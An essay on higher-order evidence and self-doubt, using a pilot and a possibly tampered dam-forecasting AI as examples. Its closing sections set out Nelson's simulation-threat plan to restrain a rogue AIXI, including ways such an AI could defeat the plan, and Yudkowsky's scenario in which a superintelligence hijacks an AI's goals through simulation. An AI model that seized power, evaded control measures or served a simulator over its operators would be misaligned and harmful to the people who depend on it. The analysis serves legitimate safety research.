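Under Independence, there is reasoning the pilot can't rely on, but she needs a further rule to set her new credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes one that Elga proposed in 2007 for disagreements between people. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in such circumstances. The circumstances include how much coffee each of you has had and whether one of you is prone to a mistake that is easy to make on this problem. For the pilot, that probability is 50%, the success rate at her altitude.

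Christensen prefers a similar rule, on which the agent's final credence matches the independent hypothetical credence. Like a correction based on a track record, this rule can raise a credence as well as lower it. For example, if someone hoping to go hiking puts the chance of rain at 0.5 and then learns that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather, she would raise her estimate.

Both rules start from the answer the agent actually reached, which is a problem if she made a mistake. Suppose pilots at a lower altitude are right 70% of the time, and a pilot whose gauges support "enough fuel" mistakenly concludes "not enough". If she matches her confidence to her reliability, she will be 0.7 confident of the wrong answer. Under Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz's principle of Evidential Calibration (2015), she should instead be 0.7 confident that she has enough fuel. Her expected reliability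 still determines how confident she should be, but the first-order evidence determines which answer she should be confident of. However, the pilot cannot knowingly apply this principle, because she would have to work out which answer the gauges support, and she may have got that wrong.

Another approach ties an agent's credence to its beliefs about what it would be rational to believe. Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, examines the following principle:

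Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

Cr stands for the agent's credences and Pr for the credences that would be most rational in its situation. The principle requires the agent's credence in A to be n on the supposition that the most rational credence in A is n. If the agent is unsure what the rational credence is, its own credence should be the average of the possible values, weighted by how probable it thinks each is. The calculation that led Aisha to 0.5 is an average of this kind.

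Christensen motivates the principle with the example of a gambler who studies a lot of data about a horse race and gives a horse a 0.4 chance of finishing in the money. A completely trustworthy oracle then tells him that the rational credence on his data is 0.7. It would be odd for him to accept this and stay at 0.4. If the oracle tells him only that the figure lies between 0.6 and 0.8, he should still move his credence into that range.

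### The unmarked clock

But the principle fails in a case that Christensen adapts from Timothy Williamson. Chloe is looking at a clock with no markings and only a minute hand, which jumps from one minute to the next. It looks to her as if the hand is at 21 minutes past, but she can't be sure. Suppose her credences are exactly right for someone with her eyesight: 0.3 for minute 21, 0.2 each for minutes 20 and 22, 0.1 each for minutes 19 and 23, and a little for positions further away. If the hand were at some other minute, the rational credences would have the same shape but peak at that minute. Chloe knows all this.

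Her credence of 0.3 in minute 21 is rational if the hand is at 21. If the hand is at 20 or 22, the rational credence in minute 21 is only 0.2, and if it is at 19 or 23, it is 0.1. No position would make it higher than 0.3. Weighted by their probabilities, these figures average about 0.2, so under Rational Reflection she should lower her credence, even though we assumed it was exactly right.

The rational credence that the hand is at minute 21 is 0.3 only if the hand is actually there. So if Chloe supposes that the rational credence is 0.3, she should be certain, on that supposition, that the hand is at 21. But Rational Reflection requires her to be only 0.3 confident.

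One reply to the puzzle is that an ideally rational Chloe would be certain where the hand was, because each position gives her a slightly different visual experience. Christensen rejects this because, even if Chloe never misreads her experience, she has no grounds for being certain that she never does. *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* (McCutcheon 2018) instead argues that ideal agents are subject only to random error, never systematic error, and that the criticism of Rational Reflection overlooks this.

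Elga keeps the example and changes the principle, in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013). His replacement is known as New Rational Reflection:

Cr(A | Pr is ideal) = Pr(A | Pr is ideal)

An agent who supposes that a certain set of credences is ideal should adopt the credences that set would recommend to someone who had also learned that it was ideal. The old principle treated the ideally rational credences as an expert with the same evidence as the agent. But once Chloe supposes that a set of credences is ideal, she has information that set does not take into account. The credences that are rational when the hand is at 21 assign minute 21 a probability of only 0.3. Given the added information that they are ideal, they assign it 1, as Chloe does on the same supposition. This removes the conflict, so she can keep her credence of 0.3.

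The drawback is that Chloe's credence no longer equals her best estimate of the rational one, which is a mild form of epistemic akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Elga's explanation of why this is harmless here. Chloe can predict how the rational credence will differ from the truth, so matching her estimate of the rational credence would take her further from the truth. A forecaster reading a gauge with no fine markings is in the same position. It may think that its credence in the most likely reading is probably higher than the evidence supports, but this is not a reason to lower it. Aisha can't use this defense, because nothing about her case suggests that the answer supported by her gauges is a poor guide to how much fuel she has.

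### Does this ignore evidence and excuse mistakes?

Thomas Kelly objects that these views let facts about people's opinions swamp the evidence. In one of his examples, which Christensen retells, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One person, Right, arrives at 0.2, and another, Wrong, arrives at 0.8. They have reason to consider each other equally reliable, so a simple version of the view requires both to move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that both have to move equally far when only one responded properly to the evidence.

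In the second example, the evidence again supports 0.2, but Wrong arrives at 0.7 and Wronger at 0.9. They then average their estimates and adopt 0.8. Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken credences is enough to make the result rational. The same problem could arise for a single agent who reasoned badly, learned that it might be impaired and adjusted its confidence accordingly.

Christensen agrees that the people in the second example are not rational, but denies that his view implies they are. First, a belief can be irrational because of how someone arrived at it, and everyone in the example except Right relied partly on botched reasoning. Second, a rule for responding to disagreement covers only one piece of evidence, so it can't be expected to correct every other error a person has made. Wrong and Wronger responded correctly to each other's opinions, but they still have the original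 evidence, which should have led them to 0.2.

This answers the charge that the view excuses mistakes, but it does little to help an agent who has made one. A pilot who has misread her gauges and allows for the effect of altitude on her judgment still has an error she can't see. The view implies that she should have read the gauges correctly, but that gives her nothing to act on. This problem doesn't count against Independence in particular, because no rule can guarantee that an agent will notice a mistake it can't detect.

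The charge of ignoring evidence is harder to dismiss in Right's case, because Right made no mistake and still has to move from 0.2 to 0.5. Kelly thinks Right should stop well short of 0.5, since the two opinions support opposite conclusions and the original evidence favours 0.2. Christensen accepts this for an outsider who sees the evidence and both opinions. The outsider can use Right's opinion to check her own reading of the evidence, but Right can't check her reasoning by noting that she agrees with herself. For Right, the only new information is that an equally reliable person disagrees. She moves away from what the original evidence supports because she respects misleading evidence, and Christensen does not regard that as a failure of rationality.

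Justin (2025) notes in *More hope for conciliationism* that the view that people should become much less confident in the face of such disagreement has received mostly negative attention since philosophers first proposed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield both argue that if evidence of impairment affects what an agent should believe, it will predictably lead an ideally rational thinker away from the truth.

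### Changing what the evidence is taken to show

In *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*, Skipper tries to avoid the conflict between respecting the evidence and doubting oneself. He proposes that higher-order evidence works by changing which conditional beliefs are rational. A conditional belief is a belief about what is true given certain evidence, such as the belief that it has recently rained, given that the streets are wet.

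In Skipper's example, John believes that he is a better driver than average, and his long experience and good crash record support this. Then he reads that drivers, especially men, tend to overestimate their own skill. On Skipper's account, John should no longer conclude from his record that he is better than average, because he should now take the record to show less. His total evidence no longer supports his old belief, so he can give up that belief without ignoring any of the evidence.

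This would explain why higher-order evidence casts doubt on whether a belief was ever justified, and why it affects only the agent whose reasoning is in doubt. It gives nobody else a reason to revise their view of what the original evidence shows.

The proposal also differs from the calculations with forged readings, in which the dam system kept its conditional credences fixed and updated on the news that someone might have altered its inputs. If someone may have edited the code that weighs the readings, Skipper's view implies that the system should revise its opinion of what those readings show. But he works with plain belief and disbelief instead of numbers, so his account doesn't determine how large the revision should be. The system would still need something like Christensen's independent hypothetical credence to get from 0.95 to a new figure.

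### When someone chose the direction of the error

A pilot who suspects hypoxia has no reason to think it biases her judgement toward one answer over another. An outsider who tampers with an AI's forecast, however, usually wants a particular answer, and if the AI knows which one, it should take that into account when correcting the forecast.

Two of Christensen's examples show the difference between doubting that an estimate is exactly right and having reason to think it is too high. Ava and Brayden each give a 0.7 chance that a Democrat will be the next US president. Ava doubts that 0.7 is exactly what her evidence supports, but she has no more reason to think it too high than too low, so she can leave it where it is. Brayden, a staunch Republican, learns that he almost always overestimates the chance of unpleasant outcomes and never underestimates it, so he should lower his credence.

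Christensen notes that a pilot who is almost certain she has enough fuel should become less confident if her reasoning may be wrong, even if she doesn't know in which direction. Doubt moves very small risk estimates toward the middle for the same reason.

Suppose the dam system knows that someone edited its code to either multiply or divide its estimated odds that the dam will hold by 19. If it doesn't know which, assume it considers the two equally likely after seeing the output. The table shows what credence it should have that the dam will hold.

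| What the system knows about the edit | Output of 0.5 | Output of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction unknown | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| It favours "holds" | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| It favours "fails" | 0.95 | 0.997 |

If the system outputs 0.5 and doesn't know in which direction it was manipulated, it is in Ava's position and does not have to change its estimate, even though it is certain that the output is wrong. Once it knows the direction, the same output becomes strong evidence for one outcome or the other. The system should lower an estimate of 0.95 if it doesn't know the direction, but raise it if the outsider was trying to make it forecast a failure.

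Independence allows the system to use this information, because the outsider's aim is a fact about how the forecast came about. But the system has to learn that aim from something other than the forecast, such as the outsider's messages or his financial interest in the dam. It can't reason that because the dam is safe, anyone who interfered must have been trying to make it look dangerous, which would be another form of the volunteer's argument for his own immunity.

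### When the outsider changes the standards

Elga describes a case of deliberate interference that is harder to correct. Jill believes in God and her twin brother Jack does not. Their parents reveal that they tossed a coin when the twins were infants, then gave one a treatment that made arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and the other a treatment with the opposite effect.

Elga thinks the right response depends on what such an influence does. If it makes people misapply their own standards of reasoning, it is like hypoxia, and they should become less confident. If it changes the standards themselves and people apply the new ones perfectly, he thinks learning about it gives them no special reason to lower their confidence. If it did, he argues, no reasonable person could stand by her judgements while believing that a coin toss had determined how she makes them. But Jill could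 see the drugs demonstrated on other people and watch a video of her parents tossing the coin. She should then believe what they told her, and she will still end up with some opinion about God.

Elga doesn't extend this to perception. If a coin toss last night determined whether your brain was put in a vat and fed false experiences, you can't just say that you were lucky, because you can step back from your experiences and treat them as possibly misleading, as a driver does with a mirror that makes cars look further away than they are. He thinks you can't always step back in this way from your judgement as a whole.

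On Elga's view, the dam system seems to have a reason to correct its forecast if an outsider makes it misapply its rules for weighing readings, but not if the outsider replaces the rules. More thorough tampering would then be harder for the system to correct. But Elga's examples involve a coin toss, which is unrelated to the truth and favours neither answer. An outsider who picks rules because they produce the answer "holds" is more like a biased source, and the system may already have a rule against trusting biased sources. If so, relying on the new rules would violate one of the system's own standards, and by Elga's test it should become less confident. The outsider could prevent this only by removing that rule as well.

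## The case for keeping the estimate the evidence supports

Aisha's altitude doesn't affect her fuel or her gauges, so some philosophers conclude that if she read the gauges correctly, she should stay 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel, even after the warning about thin air. By the same argument, a dam forecaster that has weighed its readings correctly should keep its estimate of 0.95, even after it finds signs that someone edited its code.

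### An entailment survives the warning

The argument is clearest if the evidence entails the answer, which means that the answer can't be false if the evidence is true. Suppose Aisha's instruments show 600 litres in the tank and the flight takes 500. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, argues that a duty to suspend judgement would then conflict with a rule that still applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia lays out a version of the argument in steps:

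1. Aisha's evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. The news about the altitude adds to her evidence and removes nothing, so her evidence still entails it.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality requires Aisha to believe that she has enough fuel.
5. If the news defeats her belief, rationality also requires her to suspend judgement.
6. So rationality requires her to break one of its own requirements.

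Smithies defends the second step in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*. Adding a premise never breaks an entailment, even if the new premise is "I botched this deduction". A conclusion is also at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises that entail it. In the example, hypoxia impairs arithmetic but not eyesight, so Aisha has no new reason to doubt what she read off the instruments. If her premises had a joint probability of 0.99 before the warning, they still do, so the probability that she has enough fuel is still at least 0.99. Learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red is different, because it does lower the probability that the wall is red.

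Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the problem also arises without entailment. Suppose someone sees snow falling outside and believes it is snowing. She then gets misleading evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people misjudge how things look to them. The usual rule is to trust appearances unless there is reason to think they are a bad guide in the circumstances. The drug would affect only her grasp of how things look, so she has no such reason, and the rule still requires her to believe it is snowing.

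### Exceptions, rankings and a rule for everything

The obvious reply is to add an exception to the third step, so that people should believe what their evidence entails unless they have reason to think they are impaired. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that someone could also have evidence that they had misapplied the amended rule, or that the amended rule was wrong. She thinks every further exception would face the same problem.

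Suppose, for example, that the dam system learns it is likely to make mistakes whenever it tries to update by Bayes' rule. If it updates on this news, it has evidence that the result is flawed, so on the view she opposes it should not accept the result. On that view, the system could never rationally take the news into account by updating.

Christensen accepts that Aisha faces a real dilemma in which every option breaks some requirement, but he thinks lowering her confidence is her best option. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it the best. Neither of the conflicting rules specifies which matters more, and a third rule that gave one of them priority would just be another rule in the conflict.

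A ranking of the rules would determine which one to follow when they conflict. But Aisha could get evidence that the ranking was wrong, or that she was applying it badly. If this evidence counts, she needs a further ranking to decide when to trust the first, and so on. Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that finite beings could follow an endless hierarchy. If the evidence doesn't count, one rule is immune to doubt after all.

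The remaining option is a single "Über-rule", which pairs every possible situation with the right response and so can't conflict with another rule. Lasonen-Aarnio imagines someone studying a chart of the rule when a trustworthy oracle announces that the entry for this very situation is wrong. A defender could delete the entry, but would then have to admit that some situations have no rational response. Her main objection is that the rule could not guide anyone, because nobody could express it in a finite set of informative generalizations. It would also mean that familiar rules, such as trusting appearances unless there is reason not to, were never correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that anyone willing to exempt one rule from doubt needs to explain why the ordinary rules can't be exempt too.

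In *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?*, Bradley (2019) argues that evidence can defeat any simple rule, and that only the Über-rule, which covers everything, needs no qualification. He accepts that no simple rules then connect the facts of a situation with what a person should believe, and that the Über-rule is unwieldy and possibly infinitely long. How much this matters depends on what a rule is for. An infinite rule could be correct about every case, just as an infinite list of the prime numbers could be correct although nobody could write it out. But engineers building the rule into a dam forecaster would have to use an approximation, which would bring back the problem of missing exceptions.

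Others deny that the conflict arises. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas*, replies that ordinary rules can include provisos for evidence of impairment. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, argues that some theories of higher-order defeat escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument, though two other problems she raises still threaten them.

Lasonen-Aarnio says her objections to the Über-rule and to endless rankings are not conclusive. She tentatively concludes that a belief can be rational even if there is strong evidence that it isn't. The correct rules might require Aisha to trust her calculation and also to believe she probably got it wrong. Lasonen-Aarnio sees no contradiction in this, because a reason to believe a rule is flawed is not yet a reason to stop following it.

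### What the pilot should think of her own reasoning

Philosophers who would keep Aisha's estimate at 0.99 disagree about what she should believe about herself. Their views on the original example, where pilots at her altitude are right half the time, are roughly as follows.

| View | Credence that she has enough fuel | Credence that the gauges support "enough fuel" |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast | 0.99 | Close to 1 |
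| Level-splitting | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Independence with calibration | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson all defend level-splitting. It is attractive because Aisha ignores none of her evidence. She uses the gauges to judge the fuel and the altitude to judge herself. The drawback is clearer at an altitude where pilots are right only 20% of the time. There she would be 0.99 confident that she had enough fuel and 0.8 confident that her gauges supported the opposite answer. This would be epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief that one judges to be irrational.

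Steadfast philosophers reject this combination. Michael Titelbaum holds that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality", and he argues from the premise that akrasia is irrational. Suppose rationality requires a belief and someone mistakenly thinks that rationality forbids it. If she holds the belief, she is akratic, and if she gives it up, she violates the requirement. Either way she is not fully rational, so a fully rational person could not make the mistake. Titelbaum allows that she may be unsure which situation she is in. Eyal Tal also defends the steadfast view partly on the grounds that akrasia is irrational.

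Field (2020) argues in *Anti-Exceptionalism About Requirements of Epistemic Rationality* that a person's total evidence can sometimes support false beliefs about what rationality requires, just as it can on other topics. A dam system that learned statistics from a reputable textbook with a misprinted formula would seem to be an example.

Smithies gives a subtler version of the steadfast view. He thinks Aisha's evidence always makes it certain what that evidence supports, but can mislead her about how she formed her belief. He compares her to a mother who knows there is good evidence that her son is innocent of a crime, but suspects that she believes it out of wishful thinking. The mother can coherently keep her belief while doubting her motives. Similarly, an ideal Aisha could conclude that her reasoning was probably faulty but led her by luck to the answer the gauges support. Smithies does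 not recommend this to real pilots, because he thinks they could not be sensitive enough to the evidence to reason this way.

### A perfect record that nobody checked

Sophie Horowitz argues that if Aisha can rationally be akratic once, she can use her beliefs to prove that she is reliable. Suppose she does ten such calculations at altitude. After each one she is almost certain that her answer is right, so she marks it correct. Ten correct answers out of ten are about 900 times as probable for a pilot who is right 99% of the time as for one who is right half the time. Even if she started only 1% confident that she was immune to the altitude, she would end up about 90% confident, without checking any answer against the fuel left in the tank. The dam system would do the same if it graded its old forecasts by recalculating them instead of checking which dams had held.

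The level-splitter's numbers are also hard to combine. If Aisha is 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel, but only 0.5 confident that the gauges support that answer, she must assign a probability of at least 0.49 to having enough fuel while the gauges indicate otherwise. But she knows her gauges mislead only one time in a hundred. Dorst (2020), in *Evidence*, describes level-splitters as denying any rational connection between beliefs about the world and beliefs about one's own rationality. Denying that connection does not remove the difficulty, because the 0.49 follows from the rules of probability alone.

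Akrasia is harmless in the case of the unmarked clock, but Horowitz would allow it only where the evidence predictably points toward falsehoods. Weatherson thinks this condition is too narrow, as do John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio. But anyone defending a looser condition would still have to explain why Aisha may treat gauges that are right 99% of the time as if they were wrong half the time.

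The steadfast view avoids this problem because Aisha never doubts what the gauges support. But then she doesn't need to build up a record, since she can dismiss the danger to her reasoning on her first flight.

### Why the warning makes good reasoners less accurate

Scoring credences by squared error shows why Horowitz and Schoenfield think evidence of impairment predictably misleads ideal reasoners. If a claim is true, the score is the squared distance between the credence and 1. If it is false, the score is the squared distance between the credence and 0. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.99 scores 0.0001 if the claim is true and about 0.98 if it is false, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

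Suppose many pilots do Aisha's calculation and half of them pick the wrong answer. The table shows their average loss, allowing for the one time in a hundred that the gauges are misleading.

| Pilots | Stay 0.99 confident of their answer | Drop to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Those who reasoned correctly | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Those who reasoned wrongly | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| All pilots | 0.49 | 0.25 |

An ideal reasoner is always in the first row. She would do better to keep her 0.99 every time, and anyone can work this out before she takes off. By contrast, an agent who responds rationally to ordinary evidence can expect to become more accurate.

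*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) shows that the standard way of deriving rules of rationality from accuracy supports the steadfast view. Before takeoff, Aisha can plan what to believe if the gauges read a certain way. The most accurate plan is to be 0.99 confident in the answer the gauges support, whether or not she has hypoxia. But the calculation assumes that she will carry out the plan, and hypoxia might prevent her from doing so.

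### Planning for one's own mistakes

Schoenfield therefore distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Suppose you need to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late. The best plan to follow is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to make may be to leave at 10:00. The best plan to follow is the one that is best if you succeed in following it, while the best plan to make depends also on what will happen if you adopt it and fail.

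The usual accuracy arguments rely on the first kind of plan. *Best Laid Plans* quotes Schoenfield's definition of the rational plan as the one an agent would choose in advance to maximize the expected accuracy of the credences its followers would adopt. Schoenfield argued in 2015 that philosophers who think people should lower their confidence in cases like Aisha's can't accept this account of rationality. They can appeal to the second kind of plan instead. A pilot who plans to believe what the gauges support, but picks the wrong answer half the time, has an expected inaccuracy of 0.49, compared with 0.25 if she plans to lower her confidence to 0.5.

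This comparison sometimes favours keeping the calculation. If more than 75% of pilots reasoned correctly, staying at 0.99 would on average do better than dropping to 0.5. An intermediate credence would do better still. If 90% of pilots were right, the best credence would be about 0.89, which is also the calibrated one.

Horowitz raises two objections to evaluating plans by what happens when someone makes them. First, the best plan might be to eat a sandwich before reasoning, which is sensible advice but not a rule about what to believe. Smithies would exclude this plan by counting only a plan's direct effects on the beliefs in question. Second, the best plan may vary from person to person, in which case there would be no general argument for lowering one's confidence. This is less of a problem for the dam system, because its engineers can choose a plan for that particular system and the kinds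 of failure they expect of it.

Smithies has a different worry, about belief rather than credence. He asks why the risk of a false belief in the bad cases isn't balanced by the chance of a true belief in the good ones. The answer depends on how one measures error. If error were the distance from the truth rather than the square of that distance, staying at 0.99 and dropping to 0.5 would both give an average error of 0.5, so neither would be better. But plain distance is a poor measure, because someone who is 0.7 confident that a dam will hold can expect a better score by claiming to be certain.

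### Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument

In the draft *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield (2025) asks whether the conflict with Bayesian updating would disappear if the pilot treated her reasoning like any other instrument. In Schoenfield's version, the pilot starts with a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles and a credence of 0.5 that the readings support "enough fuel". She thinks the readings over, judges that they do, and raises both credences. Ground control then tells her that she has had hypoxia and that her reasoning was no better than chance, so she returns both credences to 0.5.

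This avoids all the trouble with accuracy. It also explains why she goes back to 0.5 in particular. An instrument that does no better than chance leaves a prior unchanged, so a pilot who started out 0.8 confident that she had enough fuel would return to 0.8. But if she was confident from the start that the readings support "enough fuel", as on the usual account, it is hard to see why bad news about her brain would take her to 0.5.

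However, Schoenfield finds a contradiction in the proposal. If the pilot should be 0.5 confident that the readings support "enough fuel" before she has thought about them, the principles connecting the two credences imply that she should also be 0.5 confident of having enough fuel, given the readings alone. The readings alone would then support neither answer, but the example assumes that they strongly support one.

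If the readings support "enough fuel" only in combination with her judgement about them, it is unclear what she has judged. If she has followed the argument, she knows that the readings alone support neither answer, so she can't sensibly judge that they support "enough fuel", or even give that claim a credence of 0.5. According to Schoenfield, the proposal fails because it uses rationality both as what the instrument measures and as the rules for using the instrument.

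She sketches a way out that drops the assumption that the pilot is uncertain about rationality. The pilot has an instantaneous credence, which is the answer she would give within a few seconds, and a reflective credence, which she would reach after careful thought. Before takeoff, her instantaneous credence is 0.5 and her reflective credence is already high. Her instantaneous credence changes when she learns the result of her reflection, because she normally defers to it, and changes back when she learns that she has hypoxia.

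Her reflective credence doesn't follow Bayes' rule. To explain why, Schoenfield compares it to the opinions a person would have if she read every piece of paper within arm's reach. If someone moves a newspaper with a weather forecast to the other side of the room, these opinions change although she has learned nothing. Hypoxia similarly puts the result of clear thinking out of reach. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what she herself does when she gives up a belief, not as a theory of ideal agents.

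The model suits a computer fairly well. Before the dam system runs a long simulation, it can be uncertain what the output will be while still being certain what rationality requires. It can then discount the output for possible tampering, as it did when someone might have forced the answer "holds". This works only if the code that does the discounting is intact.

### A belief that fits the evidence and a habit that doesn't serve

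Ignoring the warning still looks dogmatic. If Aisha set off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers, most people would think her reckless even if her calculation was perfect. Thomas Kelly has argued that dogmatism in such cases is not inherently irrational. Many other philosophers use more than one standard to try to explain what Aisha does wrong, while still holding that her evidence supports her belief.

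Lasonen-Aarnio's second standard concerns Aisha's dispositions as a pilot. Her belief may fit her evidence, but keeping it after the warning shows a habit of ignoring such warnings, which will lead her into error when one is true. Critics can therefore call her unreasonable without calling the belief irrational. This also suggests a reply to the track-record objection, since marking one's own answers is a bad habit even if each answer fits the evidence.

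Smithies objects that, on Lasonen-Aarnio's view, the pilot can still know that she has enough fuel, yet her family could justly be angry with her for acting on that knowledge. He argues that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it comes from a reliable sensitivity to evidence. A pilot who ignores a warning about hypoxia would probably also ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a slip in her arithmetic, so she lacks this sensitivity. On his account, she therefore didn't know she had enough fuel even before the warning. A second pilot who did the same calculation but would abandon her answer if warned did know she had enough fuel, until she heard the warning.

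Smithies distinguishes ideal from non-ideal rationality. By the ideal standard, Aisha should believe what her evidence supports, but by the non-ideal standard she should suspend judgement, because trying to meet the ideal is likely to backfire. He compares her to Professor Procrastinate, a character from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. The professor would do best to accept an invitation to review a book and finish on time, but he probably won't finish, so he should decline. Joshua DiPaolo draws a similar line between norms for ideal and for non-ideal agents. Alex Worsnip instead separates responding to the evidence from being coherent. On his view, Aisha responds to her evidence if she keeps her belief, and she is coherent if she lowers her confidence to match her doubts.

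These views help explain why people react so differently to the example, but an operator deciding whether to evacuate a valley needs one number. Under Smithies's ideal standard, the forecaster should report 0.95 if that is what the readings support. That figure is useful only to someone who knows that the forecaster weighed the readings correctly. After a suspicious log entry, neither the operator nor the forecaster knows this, so they can apply only the non-ideal standard.

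Even so, that standard does not always favour a large correction, particularly if outsiders can plant false warnings. Suppose a genuine edit makes the dam system's output random, while a planted log entry leaves the calculation intact. Keeping 0.95 then has a lower expected squared error than going back to 0.5, as long as fewer than half of the warnings are genuine. If one in five is genuine, the best credence is 0.86.

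## When the manipulator makes the estimate true by simulating the agent

An outsider could also leave the dam system alone and change the facts its estimate describes. Suppose he runs 999 copies of the system on his own computers and gives each copy the same gauge readings as the real one. He controls what the copies see afterwards and plans to show them all a dam bursting. The real system learns of this plan from a source it trusts. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 systems, it has a 0.999 chance of being a copy, so its probability of seeing the dam hold is 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.001. It forecasts a failure, and the operators evacuate a valley that was probably safe.

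The outsider did not alter any reading, record, prior or line of code, and the calculation contains no mistake. A second set of gauges would not help, because he could give the copies those readings too.

### Nelson's plan to restrain a rogue AI

Rolf Nelson proposed using copies like these to control a dangerous AI. His blog post *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007) is about a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its observations by weighing computer programs and acts to collect as much reward as possible. In the post's scenario, Alice and Bob both offer to build a safe AI. Alice would succeed, while Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody knows which of them is competent. They toss a coin to decide who builds the AI. Before the toss, Alice announces that her safe AI would later run a copy of Bob's AI in a simulated world, giving it the observations it would have had if Bob had won.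 Her AI would cut off the copy's reward unless the copy treated people well.

Bob's AI therefore can't tell whether it is real or a copy. Nelson sets its reward at 1 for taking over the world ruthlessly and 0.999 for taking over but leaving people their freedom. A copy gets 0 for being ruthless and 0.999 for being restrained. If s is the probability that the AI is a copy, the expected rewards are:

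Ruthless: (1 − s) × 1 + s × 0 = 1 − s

Restrained: 0.999

Restraint is better whenever s is above 0.001. AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, so the AI would still show restraint if the hypothesis that it is a copy took nearly ten bits more than the hypothesis that it is real. But the AI must be able to predict what Alice's AI would do. If it can't, it will ignore the threat, because Nelson's version of AIXI assumes it will get no reward in any scenario it can't compute.

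Nelson, writing on the same blog as *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), listed several ways the plan could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, or its builders might program it to be certain that its world is real. It might create many copies of itself, which would make it more likely that any given copy was in the world where Bob won. Or it might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even if giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson considered an AI irrational if it rejected the possibility of a simulation, because AIs in its position would do better on average by accepting that possibility. He didn't say the same of an AI that refuses to be manipulated. He thought the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying as a last line of defence.

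### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Nelson then came across a similar case in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. It has created a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, and the duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his own. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be 0.5 confident that he is the duplicate, and so should surrender. He can't tell which one he is by remembering his childhood, because the duplicate has the same memories.

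Elga's conclusion rests on Indifference, his principle that an agent should give equal credence to being each individual in its world whose experiences it can't tell apart from its own. He defends this with a case in which researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, so his credence in heads should still be 0.1. Combined with two less controversial claims, this implies that if both men woke up, each should give equal credence to being Al and to being the duplicate.

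Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this reasoning is circular. Suppose the man who wakes up would have been 0.9 confident that he was Al if both men had woken. Then learning that only one of them woke is evidence about the coin:

P(heads, given that he is the only one awake) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

His credence in heads stays at 0.1 only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either man. Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that one could accept the claim about the coin as a premise because it is plausible in its own right. They don't find it plausible, but they regard equal credence as a reasonable default and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

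Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects the principle itself. He thinks it confuses risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability, with uncertainty, where there isn't. On his view, even if 999 copies of the dam system were running, the system would not have to be 0.999 confident that it was a copy.

Even if Indifference is right, it applies only within a single possible world. Elga calls it absurd to give equal credence to every situation that would feel the same, since you would then have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living your ordinary life. This matters if the dam system doesn't know whether anyone is running copies. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.001 chance that someone is running a million copies, and that otherwise there are none. If it keeps that 0.001 fixed and divides it among the individuals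 in that world, its probability of being a copy is just under 0.001. But if it weights each possible world by the number of individuals in the system's position, the probability is about 0.999. Only an agent that reasons the second way can be almost certain it is a copy with so little evidence that copies exist.

### A superintelligence that sends no message

Yudkowsky credits Paul Christiano with recognizing that such copies are a security problem, and Nelson with an earlier, less general version of the idea. In Nelson's plan, a safe AI uses simulations to restrain a dangerous one. Yudkowsky worries that a distant superintelligence could use simulations to take control of an AI that people had built to serve them.

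The target is an AI whose goals refer to whatever causes its sense data. For example, an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want has to work out who is typing the commands it receives. If it concludes that the most probable cause is a simulator, it may start serving the simulator. Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its sense data as a part of the world it is reasoning about.
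2. It expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens here, and to use a logical decision theory. Roughly, this means choosing as if one's choice also determined what an accurate model of oneself would predict.
3. Someone can redirect its goals by changing its beliefs about its environment.

The superintelligence never has to contact the AI, because the harm comes from the AI's own predictions about it. It would prefer the AI to expect simulations without having to run them. But if the AI could predict the superintelligence well enough to tell whether it would run them, the superintelligence would have to do so. Yudkowsky thinks this would take few resources compared with what the superintelligence could gain, which is control of everything the AI might later control.

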